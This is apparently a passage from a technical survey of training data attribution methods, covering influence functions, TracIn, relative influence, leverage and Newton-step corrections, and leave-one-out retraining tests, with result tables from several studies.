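To measure cancellation on a set of weights, Yeh and colleagues added up the lengths of the individual gradients, multiplied by the learning rate, and divided by how far the weights moved between saved checkpoints. In a small network that classifies news articles, this ratio was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the other weights. They then computed scores from each layer with TracIn, a gradient-product method. To test the scores, they removed the examples ranked most helpful or most harmful to a test article, retrained, and measured the change in the prediction for the correct class.

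| Layer used | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing helpful examples | Change after removing harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

The first layer of a language model holds the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word. In larger tests with BERT, embedding scores did much better than last-layer scores. On a dataset of toxic comments, removing the examples rated most helpful by embedding scores changed the prediction by −0.100 on average, compared with −0.013 for last-layer scores. These averages cover 40 test comments, with 10 retraining runs for each number of examples removed.

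That is strong evidence that embedding scores find influential examples, but weaker evidence that cancellation is the reason. An embedding score is nonzero only if two texts share a word or a marker such as the one that opens every text, so it also favours similar wording. On the same dataset, a baseline that replaced the last layer's measure of similarity with word overlap reached −0.067, closing most of the gap between the last layer and the embeddings. This baseline did not help on a harder task, judging whether one sentence implies another, where embedding scores still did well.

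Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute both the criterion and the choice of layer. They fine-tuned four language models, with 355 million to 7 billion parameters, on eight language-understanding tasks after flipping 20% of the training labels. They scored the examples separately with the embeddings, four groups of attention layers and the final classification layer. For each set of scores, they removed the lowest-scoring 30% of examples and retrained. Across three of the models, the correlation between a layer group's cancellation ratio and the accuracy after retraining stayed between −0.3 and 0.3. They also proved that adding a parameter with extreme cancellation can widen the gap between the scores of a mislabelled example and a clean one, but did not show that this is common.

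Early and middle attention layers usually did best. For Mistral 7B, the largest model, the best layers beat the worst by 10–15% in test accuracy, and the worst was generally the classification layer. So Vitel and Chhabra agree with the 2022 paper that the last layer is a poor default. But for RoBERTa-Large, the smallest model, TracIn did best on the embeddings, while DataInf, an approximation to influence functions that takes little compute, did best on the last group of attention layers. For Llama-3.2 1B, no choice of layer beat removing 30% of the examples at random.

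The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Yeh and colleagues removed a few examples for one query at a time and measured the effect on that query, which is closer to what an influence score estimates. Vitel and Chhabra removed almost a third of the data to improve average accuracy. They also froze the word embeddings and trained only the classification layer and small matrices added to the attention layers. Their embedding scores therefore describe parameters that training could not change, which may partly explain why those scores performed poorly. Yeh and colleagues limit their claim about the last layer to classifiers trained as a whole.

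One of the 2025 results suggests that the last layer does poorly partly because of the size of its scores. Instead of averaging scores, Vitel and Chhabra ranked the training examples separately for each layer and validation example and gave votes to the lowest-ranked ones, so that a few huge scores could not dominate. For Mistral, this raised TracIn on the classification layer from 12th place to joint first. The last layer evidently contained useful information about which labels were wrong, and averaging had hidden it. But the voting method also ignored validation examples that the model got wrong, so the improvement may not come entirely from discarding the sizes of the scores.

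Later work also finds that the choice of layer matters. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) used single layers of LLaMA-2-7B to select fine-tuning data, and the middle layers gave the best results. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) split the trainable parameters of an image generator into 128 groups and computed the LDS for each. The scores depended on component type as well as depth, and the output projections of the attention layers scored higher than other parts of the same layers.

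## Rescaling each example: gradient size and leverage

Filters, projections and frozen layers change the matrix in the influence formula. A simpler correction keeps the matrix unchanged and multiplies each training example's score by its own factor. Researchers have proposed two such factors. Relative influence lowers the scores of examples with large gradients, because these examples rank highest for too many unrelated queries. The leverage correction raises the scores of examples that strongly affect how the model fits them, because removing them changes the model more than the influence formula predicts.

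### The same examples for every query

Outliers and mislabelled examples usually have a high loss and therefore a large gradient, which makes their scores large for almost any query. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) trained a logistic regression on MNIST and looked up the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images. They found only 2,704 different training images, and the model gave the recorded labels of these images an average probability of just 0.168. For a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 2,279 images and 0.431.

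They also trained a network to predict the language of a surname. For the Russian name "Vasyukov", the six most helpful training examples were all Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese. These names shift the network's prediction strongly towards "Russian" for every query, so they are a poor explanation of its prediction for "Vasyukov".

Relative influence puts a limit on how much the model as a whole may change. Suppose we can reweight one training example, but only by enough to move the parameters a distance δ. Which example changes the query's loss the most? In the linear approximation, a weight change of ε moves the parameters by |ε| · ‖H⁻¹g‖, where g is the training gradient. The largest weight change allowed is therefore δ/‖H⁻¹g‖, and its effect on the query's loss is δ times the size of

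relative influence = qᵀH⁻¹g / ‖H⁻¹g‖

where q is the query gradient. The numerator is the ordinary influence score without the factor 1/n. For a given query, this ranks examples by the angle between the query gradient and the parameter change, and the length of the change drops out. A second version limits the expected squared change in the model's losses instead, and divides the score by the square root of the example's self-influence.

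With the first version, 8,582 different images filled the 10,000 top places for the logistic regression, and their average probability was 0.929. For "Vasyukov", the top six were now Russian names ending in "kov".

### What relative influence stops estimating

For each of 100 test images, Barshan and colleagues also retrained the logistic regression without the top-ranked example. The table gives the average size of the resulting change in the test image's loss, in the parameters, and in the losses on the whole training set (the square root of the summed squares).

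| How the example was chosen | Query's loss | Parameters | Training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| Relative influence, parameter limit | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| Relative influence, loss limit | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

Relative influence selected examples that affected the query nearly as much as the ordinary score's choices did, but had about a tenth of the effect on everything else. The ordinary score's choices had the largest average effect on the query, though standard errors of about 0.0025 make that lead uncertain. These results therefore give no sign that the ordinary score ranked the outliers too high for predicting the effect of retraining, although the outliers were bad explanations.

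A relative score no longer estimates the effect of removing an example. Suppose removing example A changes the query's loss by 0.1 and moves the parameters by 1, while removing B changes the loss by 0.001 and moves the parameters by 0.005. Dividing each loss change by the parameter change gives relative influences of 0.1 and 0.2, so B ranks first even though removing A changes the loss a hundred times as much. An example whose gradient is nearly zero can get a high relative score, and adding up relative scores doesn't predict the effect of removing a group.

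A large overall effect also doesn't have to mean that something is wrong with an example. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* analyses simple classifiers trained on data with no wrong labels. Removing a single example usually moved the parameters little, but a few examples moved them a lot, and these tended to lie near the decision boundary, where examples are informative. Relative influence lowers the scores of these examples as well as those of outliers. Barshan and colleagues suggest that someone who suspects faulty data may want to see both lists.

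*TAKE* argues that no rescaling of scores from a single checkpoint can fix the hard-sample bias described earlier. For relative influence, this looks right when the scores are self-influence, because the version with the loss limit divides self-influence by its own square root, which leaves the ranking unchanged. For other queries, the division removes the effect of gradient length but leaves the gradient's direction at the end of training, which may be a poor guide to what the model learned from the example earlier. *TAKE* therefore combines gradients from many checkpoints.

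### Response times residual

An October 2026 result shows exactly where the size of the gradient enters the score. Take a model with a single output f and the loss ½(y − f)², where y is the training target, such as the recorded price of a house. The residual is r = y − f, the amount by which the model misses. The gradient of the loss is −r∇f. If the target rises by one unit, this gradient changes by −∇f. The inverse Hessian then turns both quantities into parameter changes in the same way, so giving an example more weight has r times the effect of raising its target:

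influence of example j on prediction i = Jᵢⱼ · rⱼ

Here Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which prediction i changes as target j changes. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* proves that this is exact wherever the training gradient is zero and the Hessian is invertible. It also holds for the logistic loss, and a version with one residual per class holds for ordinary classifiers.

Suppose raising the recorded price of either of two houses by 1 would raise the predicted price of a third by 0.02. If the model's predictions for the first two houses are off by 10 and 100, their influences on the third prediction are 0.2 and 2, because deleting a house has, to first order, the same effect as replacing its recorded price with the model's prediction.

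Relative influence divides by ‖H⁻¹g‖, which cancels the size of the residual because, by the identity, r is a factor of both the numerator and the denominator. For a model with one output, relative influence is therefore J divided by how far each target can move the parameters, and it keeps only the sign of the residual.

The paper tests J and influence by refitting models after small label changes. In the MNIST test, a network with one hidden layer was trained on 2,000 images. The researchers moved between 1% and 30% of one label's weight from the right digit to a random wrong one, refitted the network from its existing parameters, and measured how its outputs on test images changed. They did this 20 times for each of five random seeds. They scored how well J and influence predicted the changes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average change. J scored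 0.92 and influence scored −0.20.

These refits changed labels rather than removing examples, so the result is not evidence that influence scores mispredict the effect of removal. Influence assigns one score to each pair of training example and query, so the score cannot depend on which class the label is changed to. According to the paper, influence correctly measures sensitivity to weights.

The choice of R² is more useful here than the comparison. Unlike the LDS, it depends on the size of the predictions:

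R² = 2ρα − α² − β²

where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual changes, α is the ratio of their standard deviations, and β is the difference between their averages, in standard deviations of the actual change. With perfect correlation and no difference in averages, predictions ten times too large give an R² of −80, and predictions ten times too small give 0.19. A removal test scored this way would expose over-scoring that a rank correlation misses, though it would be much more forgiving of under-scoring.

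### Leverage

Linear regression shows why scores can be too low. Let A be the Hessian of the summed training loss, which is n times H, so that the factor 1/n disappears. An example with inputs x and residual r has the gradient −rx and contributes xxᵀ to A. The influence formula predicts that removing it changes the parameters by

−r A⁻¹x

This uses the curvature of the full dataset, but removing the example also removes its curvature. Because the loss is quadratic, the exact change is

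−r (A − xxᵀ)⁻¹x

Now define the example's leverage as h = xᵀA⁻¹x (h stood for curvature earlier, and c will do that job from here on). Multiplying A − xxᵀ by A⁻¹x gives

(A − xxᵀ) A⁻¹x = x − x(xᵀA⁻¹x) = (1 − h) x

so (A − xxᵀ)⁻¹x = A⁻¹x/(1 − h), and

exact change = influence estimate / (1 − h)

Predictions are linear in the parameters, so the same correction is exact for them too.

| Leverage h | Estimate as a share of the true change | Correction factor |
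|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 5 |

In the earlier example of fitting a mean to 1, 2, 3 and 10, every observation has a leverage of ¼. The influence formula predicted that removing the 10 would change the mean by −1.5. Dividing this by one minus the leverage, or ¾, gives the correct change of −2.

Leverage is also the rate at which an example's prediction follows its own target, so training on an example with high leverage removes most of its residual. Suppose a model trained without a certain house would miss its price by 5. If the house has a leverage of 0.8, a model trained with it misses by only 1. The influence formula uses the error of 1, although the effect of removing the house depends on the error of 5.

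When a model fits every training example exactly, influence is zero, but removing an example can still change the model. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* analyzes this case for kernel ridge regression, a flexible relative of linear regression. As the penalty on complexity goes to zero, the residual shrinks to zero too, but leverage approaches 1. The correction factor therefore grows without limit, and the corrected estimate does not vanish.

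In a linear regression without a penalty, the examples' leverages sum to the number of parameters. With 1,000 examples, the average leverage is 0.01 for 10 parameters, which hardly matters, but 0.8 for 800 parameters, which makes the typical score five times too low.

### Newton steps and rescaled influence functions

For other losses, the counterpart of the exact formula is the Newton step. It keeps the gradient from the trained model but uses the curvature of the remaining data. To remove a set T, it changes the parameters by

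(A − Σ Aⱼ)⁻¹ Σ gⱼ

where both sums run over the examples in T, and gⱼ and Aⱼ are the gradient and Hessian of example j. The step is exact for a quadratic loss and approximate otherwise, because the curvature can change as the parameters move. Its disadvantage is the cost, since every new set needs a new inverse.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose a compromise. They compute the Newton step for each example on its own and add the steps up. In logistic regression this only requires dividing each example's influence by 1 − h, where

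h = p(1 − p) xᵀA⁻¹x

and p is the predicted probability. The scores stay additive, and the extra computation was negligible in their experiments.

They compared the two kinds of score on five tasks. For each, they fed images, sounds or emails through a fixed feature extractor and fitted a logistic regression to the extractor's output.

| Task | Features | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Natural or artificial sounds (ESC-50) | 512 | 1,600 |
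| Cats or dogs (CIFAR-10) | 2,048 | 9,600 |
| Trucks or cars (CIFAR-10) | 2,048 | 9,600 |
| Dogs or fish (ImageNet) | 2,048 | 1,800 |
| Spam or not (Enron emails) | 3,294 | 4,137 |

Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, choosing the examples at random, in clusters of similar examples or by high influence, and refitted the model each time. They plot the results but give no summary number. In nearly all the plots, the rescaled predictions lie close to the line where prediction equals outcome, and those from ordinary influence fall below it. On the cats and dogs, ordinary influence also ranked the sets in the wrong order, because how much it under-scored a set depended on how the set was chosen. The rescaled scores were less accurate on the sounds, and also on film reviews when the researchers kept only a small part of that dataset.

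The gain depends on how much each example contributes to the curvature. The two kinds of score nearly agreed when there were many more examples than features. They also agreed when the penalty on large parameters was strong, because removing examples doesn't change the penalty's curvature.

Rubinstein and Hopkins also tried a simple poisoning attack on the truck and car classifier, in which an attacker adds a test image to the training set with the wrong label so that the model will misclassify it. They estimated how much removing the planted image would change the model's output on that test image. Ordinary influence scores tended to greatly underestimate the change, while the rescaled scores were close to the refitted values. Someone using ordinary scores to search for suspiciously influential examples could therefore overlook the planted image. The experiment measured how accurate the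 estimates were, not how often a search would catch the attack. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect the method to be a secure general defence.

### Groups of examples

Leverage matters more when a whole group of training examples is removed at once. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* fitted logistic regressions to five datasets, including hospital records, spam and handwritten digits. For each dataset, the researchers built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They made most groups coherent, for example by clustering similar examples, so that removing them would change the model a lot.

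The summed scores ranked the groups well, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but they were usually too small, often by a wide margin. The exception was groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example. For these groups, the tangent-line error described earlier probably counteracts the underestimate, because it exaggerates falls in the loss.

Correlations were also high for groups that arose naturally. In one dataset, volunteers had written rules that automatically labelled texts about chemicals and diseases, and the summed scores ranked the rules by effect in exactly the right order. For sentence pairs grouped by the crowdworker who wrote them, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86.

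The researchers could not fully explain why the rankings were so good. They constructed datasets where the scores of groups and their Newton steps had opposite signs, which shows that good rankings are not guaranteed. According to a partial explanation by Rubinstein and Hopkins, scores track effects whenever most examples have similar leverage, because the correction is then nearly the same for all of them.

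Removing k identical copies of an example removes k times as much curvature as removing one, so the Newton step is the summed influence divided by 1 − kh, where h is the leverage of each copy. If h is 0.1, the Newton step is twice the summed influence for five copies and ten times the summed influence for nine. Rescaled influence functions correct each copy only for its own curvature, so they multiply the summed influence by about 1.11 in both cases.

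In the earlier example with two observations equal to 1, each has a leverage of 0.476. Dividing by 1 − h raises the estimated effect of removing one of them from 0.023 to 0.043, which is exact. But the two corrected scores add up to only 0.087, whereas removing both observations changes the model by 0.952.

The same influence score that is too low for removing an example is too high for adding one. A new copy adds curvature, so the exact change in linear regression is the influence estimate divided by 1 + h. For example, adding a second 10 to the observations 1, 2, 3 and 10 raises the mean by 1.2, while the formula predicts 1.5. For a new example unlike anything in the data, xᵀA⁻¹x can be well above 1, and a value of 9 would make the estimate ten times too large. This is a case of over-scoring in a convex, fully trained model, where it is otherwise hard to find.

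### When each approximation is accurate

Earlier error bounds for these methods assumed that the loss curves upwards by some minimum amount everywhere, which ordinary logistic regression doesn't satisfy, and were too loose to explain why the Newton step is more accurate than influence. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026, first posted in December 2025) requires the loss to curve upwards only in a region around the point that the Newton step predicts. If the curvature also changes little on the way to that point, the loss on the remaining examples has a minimum close to it.

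They then work out the errors for logistic regression with n examples, d random features and k examples removed at random, where k and d are both much smaller than √n. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the errors in the parameters are:

Newton step: kd / n²

Gap between influence and Newton step: (k^(3/2) d^(1/2) + k^(1/2) d^(3/2)) / n²

Suppose a model has d = 100 features and n = 100,000 examples, and we remove k = 1 example. The typical change in the parameters is about √(kd)/n, or 0.0001. The Newton step is then wrong by about 0.01% of that change, and the influence estimate by about 0.1%, which is d/n, roughly the average leverage. Both estimates are excellent. If we remove as many examples as there are features, the two errors are of the same order, so the Newton step's extra computation improves accuracy little.

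The theory also shows that rescaled influence functions underestimate the effect of removing many random examples. Removing a fifth of the data removes about a fifth of the curvature in every direction, but each rescaled score accounts only for the curvature from its own example. Rubinstein and Hopkins correct this by multiplying the sum of the scores by n/(n − k), here 1.25. On simulated data and film reviews, this reduced the error to about that of the Newton step.

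### Why these models under-score

The low scores in the removal tests are consistent with the earlier explanations of why scores come out too high, because those explanations don't apply to the models tested. These models are convex, so they have no negative curvature and only one minimum, and they were trained until they reached it. This rules out errors from early stopping or from retraining that lands in a different minimum. Removing examples still removes their curvature, however, and this source of error makes scores too small.

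The estimates can also be accurate for neural networks. In the label-change experiments, J predicted the refits of small networks on three tabular datasets with an R² of at least 0.99. Those networks had a penalty on large parameters and were trained until the gradient was almost zero, and refitting started from their trained parameters. Changing a label also leaves the example in the data, which largely avoids the leverage problem. Ordinary networks meet few of these conditions. For a network, the new theory guarantees at most a nearby minimum of the remaining loss, and retraining from scratch may reach a different one.

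### High leverage in a flat direction

An ordinary network can have both problems at once. Consider a single direction with curvature c, where one example supplies a share h of the curvature. Suppose the other examples already fit perfectly at the starting point, so that only this example moves the parameter. Let u be the fraction of the distance to the minimum that training has covered. For gradient descent with learning rate η and T steps, u is about 1 − e^(−ηTc). Then

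influence score / true effect = 1/u − h

The 1/u comes from unfinished training and makes the score too high, while the leverage h makes it too low. When training has finished, u is 1 and the ratio is the usual 1 − h. The table shows the ratio for a leverage of 0.8. The last column gives the ratio when both the score and the leverage are calculated with damping of 1/(ηT), which matches the length of training.

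| Distance covered | Influence | Divided by 1 − h | Damped, then rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 46 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 6.0 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 1.6 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At about 56%, the two errors cancel and the ordinary score happens to be right. Before that point, the leverage correction makes an inflated score five times worse, because it assumes that the model has reached the minimum, and a network that has barely moved along this direction hasn't. Damping first works much better early in training because it lowers both the leverage and the score, although it can still leave the score at half its proper size. Rescaled influence functions for networks should therefore probably use leverage calculated from the damped matrix.

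High leverage also tends to occur in flat directions. One example supplies only 1/n of the average loss, so a direction where it provides most of the curvature is usually flat. For example, if one of 50,000 examples has a leverage of 0.8 and its own loss has a curvature of 1 in some direction, the average loss has a curvature of 0.000025 in that direction. At a learning rate of 0.1, training would need 400,000 steps to cover 63% of the distance to the minimum along it.

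Yet networks do memorise individual mislabelled images, so training must sometimes cover most of the distance. This can happen when the example's own loss is very steep. If its curvature were 1,000 instead of 1, the same distance would take 400 steps. By this reasoning, scores are more likely to be too low for examples the network has memorised and too high for examples it has barely begun to fit.

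## Tests that remove one example and retrain

The strictest test of an influence score is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the result with the score. Koh and Liang ran this test in 2017 on a simple model, a logistic regression trained on 55,000 MNIST digits. They picked a test image that the model misclassified and took the 500 training images with the largest scores for it. They then retrained without each image in turn and plotted the change in the test image's loss against the score. The two matched closely in both size and order.

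Stopping the LiSSA series after 5,000 terms also gave accurate scores. Each term used one random training image to estimate the curvature, and the scores were averaged over ten repeats. A single repeat gave noisier scores but still found the most influential images.

Koh and Liang also tested a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, and another 500,000 lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. To save time, they measured the effect of removing an image by continuing from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps without it, instead of retraining from scratch. For the 100 images with the largest scores, the damped scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with the measured changes.

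### A kink in the loss

One of Koh and Liang's tests produced clear over-scoring with an identifiable cause. They trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that uses the hinge loss, to tell 1s from 7s. The hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − s)

where s measures how far an example lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. This loss consists of two straight pieces that meet in a kink at s = 1, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. The only curvature in the formula comes from the penalty on large weights, which contributes 0.01 in every direction. The inverse Hessian therefore multiplies every gradient by 100, and the scores greatly overestimated the effect of removing an image. In reality the weights cannot move that far, because other examples cross the kink on the way and start to push back.

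Koh and Liang then kept the trained weights but calculated the scores with a smooth substitute:

t · log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t))

At t = 0.001, this curve is almost indistinguishable from the hinge loss, but its curvature near the kink reaches 1/(4t), or 250. The new scores closely matched the effects of retraining with the original loss, with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation was still 0.91 at t = 0.1, so the exact value of t mattered little. The hinge loss is an extreme case of a loss that steepens away from the trained parameters, and the remedy was measuring the missing curvature instead of discarding directions. Many neural networks contain similar kinks because their ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged.

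### Deeper networks and weight decay

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* repeated the test on larger networks and found much worse agreement. The researchers began with an iris-classification network small enough that they could invert the exact Hessian. They trained it for 60,000 steps, then removed one example and trained it for another 7,500 steps. With weight decay, the Spearman correlation between scores and measured changes was 0.97. Without weight decay, they could not invert the Hessian until they added damping of 0.001, and the correlation was 0.51.

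Influence estimates were also less accurate for larger versions of the flower network. Widening it from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deepening it to eight layers also caused a considerable drop. The largest Hessian eigenvalue rose with depth, and the paper attributes the drop partly to this higher curvature. But high curvature alone does not make the formula wrong, because the formula divides by it. Errors arise when the curvature changes as the parameters move, which the largest eigenvalue does not measure.

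For image networks, the researchers chose the test image with the highest loss and found the 40 training images with the highest scores for it. They removed each of these images in turn and retrained, again starting from the trained parameters and continuing for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
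|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.41 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The two smallest networks had the highest correlations, which depended heavily on weight decay. The effect of weight decay was less clear in the larger networks, three of which had higher correlations on CIFAR-10 without it, by at most 0.14. With only 40 training images, a measured correlation of 0.49 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.7, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

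The choice of test image also mattered. When its loss was typical instead of the highest, LeNet's correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.28 on MNIST, and ResNet-18's fell from 0.64 to 0.25 on CIFAR-10. In the small convolutional network, the correlations were also much lower for 100 training images around the 30th percentile of scores than for the 100 with the highest scores. The lower scores covered a narrower range, so errors of the same size reduced the correlation more. Tests that use only the highest scores, as most of these did, can therefore make the whole ranking look more reliable than it is.

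On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations for a ResNet-50 were below 0.15 for both test images tried. The researchers doubted these measurements because training the network for two more epochs on all the data lowered the loss on one of the test images by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single image.

### Noise between training runs

Random variation between training runs can hide the effect of removing one example. In the earlier case, the true effect was 0.001 and the output's standard deviation between runs was 0.01. If we train once with the example and once without it, the difference between the two outputs has a standard deviation of 0.014 and a typical size of about 0.011, eleven times the true effect. A score of 0.005 is five times too large, but compared with a difference of that size, it would look less than half as large as it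 should be.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* argues that such noise, which also lowers correlations, explains many of the poor results in leave-one-out tests. Training is random, so the paper treats the trained model as a draw from a probability distribution and examines how removing an example shifts that distribution.

To test this, the researchers trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units to predict the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. They removed single examples, retrained with many seeds, and compared the network's output on one query with predictions from unrolled differentiation, which differentiates through the whole training run. The correlation was close to zero for single runs, but it rose as they averaged over more seeds and approached 0.9 with hundreds of them. They chose the seeds for the original and retrained networks independently,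 so the result did not depend on giving both the same starting weights or batch order.

These two results are consistent under the earlier formula for noisy retraining. If perfect scores reach a correlation of 0.9 with 300 runs per example, the variance from training noise is about 70 times the variance of the true effects, and the same scores would reach only 0.12 with one run. Vary and colleagues estimated the corresponding ratio at 3.43 for an image classifier, but they changed a large share of the training data at once, which has a much bigger effect than removing one example.

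A mismatch in a single run therefore does not prove over-scoring. The ImageNet correlations below 0.15 could have come from good scores or useless ones. But noise cannot explain every failure. The flower network used the full dataset at every step and restarted from its trained parameters, so neither the batch order nor the starting point varied. Its correlation without weight decay was still only 0.51.

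The experiment on the concrete dataset tested unrolled differentiation, not influence functions. In a separate test on the same dataset, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, which suggests that influence functions would have done fairly well too. But these results are all correlations, so none of them shows that the predicted changes were the right size.

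The paper does address size for EK-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation of the Hessian. It notes that predictions from such approximations can correlate well with real changes and still be wrong by a large factor, and it offers a correction that needs no retraining:

1. Take the gradient v of a training example and multiply it by the true Hessian, which costs about as much as computing a gradient.
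2. Apply the approximate inverse to the result. If the approximation were perfect, this would return v.
3. Do this for many examples, and find the single factor that brings the results closest to the original gradients.
4. Multiply every score by that factor.

If the approximate Hessian is ten times too small, its inverse is ten times too large, and the correction factor is 0.1. The researchers found they needed this correction for EK-FAC's predicted changes to look reasonable. It rescales the approximation to match the exact Hessian, so it cannot remove over-scoring that the exact Hessian would also produce, such as the excess caused by stopping training too early.

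### When only the final model is available

Averaging over hundreds of retrained models requires the original training procedure, which people who download a finished model often don't have. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose a different standard for this situation. Instead of asking how much an example contributed during training, they ask how sensitive the finished model is to it, and they measure this by further training:

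1. Start from the final parameters and continue training on all the data.
2. Start again from the same parameters and continue without the example.
3. Subtract the first model's loss on the query from the second's.
4. Repeat with different random batch orders and average the differences.

In the experiments, they changed this procedure in two ways. To leave an example out, they subtracted a small share of its loss from every batch, because skipping it only when its turn came would have made the result depend more on the batch order. They also subtracted the average result over all the left-out examples instead of the result of training on the full data, because subtracting the full-data result had left an offset that varied from epoch to epoch for some datasets.

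Wei and colleagues tested eight scoring methods on small networks for four tabular datasets, a ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10, and a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. They left out 100 examples, one at a time, for each tabular dataset and 50 for each of the others, and averaged over 100 batch orders. This took about 1,000 GPU-hours for BERT alone. They compared scores with measured effects by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two are proportional. Like correlation, cosine similarity stays the same if every score is too large by the same factor, but unlike correlation, it is affected by adding a constant to every score.

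At first, the dot product of the training and query gradients, which uses no Hessian, was among the methods that best matched the retraining results. So was DataInf, whose scores were nearly identical. Both matched less well as training continued. Influence functions computed with LiSSA or conjugate gradients, another iterative solver, held steady or improved, but they never matched as well as the dot product did at its best. Every method did much worse on the images and film reviews than on the tabular data.

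The earlier formula for unfinished training explains why the dot product works well early in training. After a small number of steps T with learning rate η, the multiplier on the gradient is about ηT in every direction, so the curvature hardly matters. As T grows, the parameters stop moving along steep directions but keep moving along flat ones, so the dot product becomes a worse description.

The two iterative influence methods used damping of 0.01, which corresponds to ηT = 100. At the learning rate of 0.03 that Wei and colleagues used for further training on the concrete data, and assuming no momentum, reaching that value takes about 3,300 steps. Before then, damping of 0.01 gives too much weight to flat directions. This fits their observation that stronger damping improved the match, and they suggest that changing the damping constant could move between the two kinds of method. Weak damping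 can't be the whole explanation, because the concrete runs reached this point and the influence scores still fell short of the dot product's early peak.

Another possible reason is that the final models had not converged. For this case, Wei and colleagues derive a more general influence function that replaces the example's gradient g with

g + H_z Δ

where H_z is the Hessian of the example's own loss and Δ is the distance that further training on all the data would move the parameters. The sum is approximately the gradient that the example would have after that training. If the model is still learning to fit the example, this gradient is smaller than g, so the ordinary score is too large as a forecast of further training. They left this version out of their experiments.

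Scores that agree with further training do not necessarily agree with retraining from scratch. On the two regression datasets, the scores were almost uncorrelated with leave-one-out retraining from scratch. One of these was the concrete dataset on which unrolled differentiation approached 0.9. The results probably differ because Wei and colleagues calculated their scores from one finished network, while the unrolled differentiation experiment averaged its predictions over many training runs. A score from one network may be accurate for that network but a poor guide to the average over all the networks that training could have produced.

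By contrast, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* reports similar correlations whether retraining started from scratch or from the trained parameters. The five-part decomposition described earlier showed a large gap between the two starting points in most networks. Leave-one-out results obtained by starting from the trained parameters, which takes less compute, are therefore uncertain evidence about retraining from scratch.

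### When no single example matters

More seeds can reduce the noise, but the effect may shrink as the training set grows. Zheng Dai and David Gifford measured this in diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, and published their study in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), they avoided retraining by building each generator as an ensemble of smaller models, each trained on a different part of the data. They could then switch off every model trained on a certain image to find out what the generator would have produced without it.

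Diario TI adds that the parts overlapped and that the prompt and starting noise stayed the same between comparisons. This design largely avoids the seed problem, because the remaining components are the same models as before. However, switching off a component also removes what it learned from the rest of its data, so the measured change is not only the effect of the missing image.

For each generated image, the researchers removed one unit of training data at a time and compared the resulting versions with the original. A unit could be one image, all photographs of one person, or all works by one artist. They call the largest difference the counterfactual radius. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) shows an example from a model trained on the work of 744 artists, with the version the model would have produced without each artist's work.

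Across 24 ensembles trained on 256 to 162,770 images, the radius shrank as the dataset grew, roughly following an inverse power law. It shrank whether the researchers compared images by pixels or by meaning, and also when they removed a constant fraction of the data. To check that the ensemble design had not caused the decline, they trained 1,282 separate models at small scale and found the same pattern.

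The trend is an average, so some outputs of large models may still depend on one image, and memorisation remains possible. The experiments did not cover commercial image generators or language models. Removing any single image can have almost no effect even when the images are essential as a group, as in the earlier case of two copies of one document.

This is a problem for any method that always returns a top-ranked example, even when no example has an effect large enough to matter. Dai and Gifford also examined methods that attribute a generated image to the most similar training image. Diario TI reports that the share of attributions they estimated to be false rose with the size of the dataset.

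Influence scores have the same weakness if people look only at the ranking. Suppose 100,000 training images all have effects of practically zero, and the errors in their scores follow a normal distribution. The highest score will then typically be about 4.4 standard deviations above zero, entirely because of error. The more examples there are, the more the highest scores tend to overstate the effects. A method could avoid this by reporting that no example had a meaningful effect, but that would require scores of the right size and an estimate of their error.

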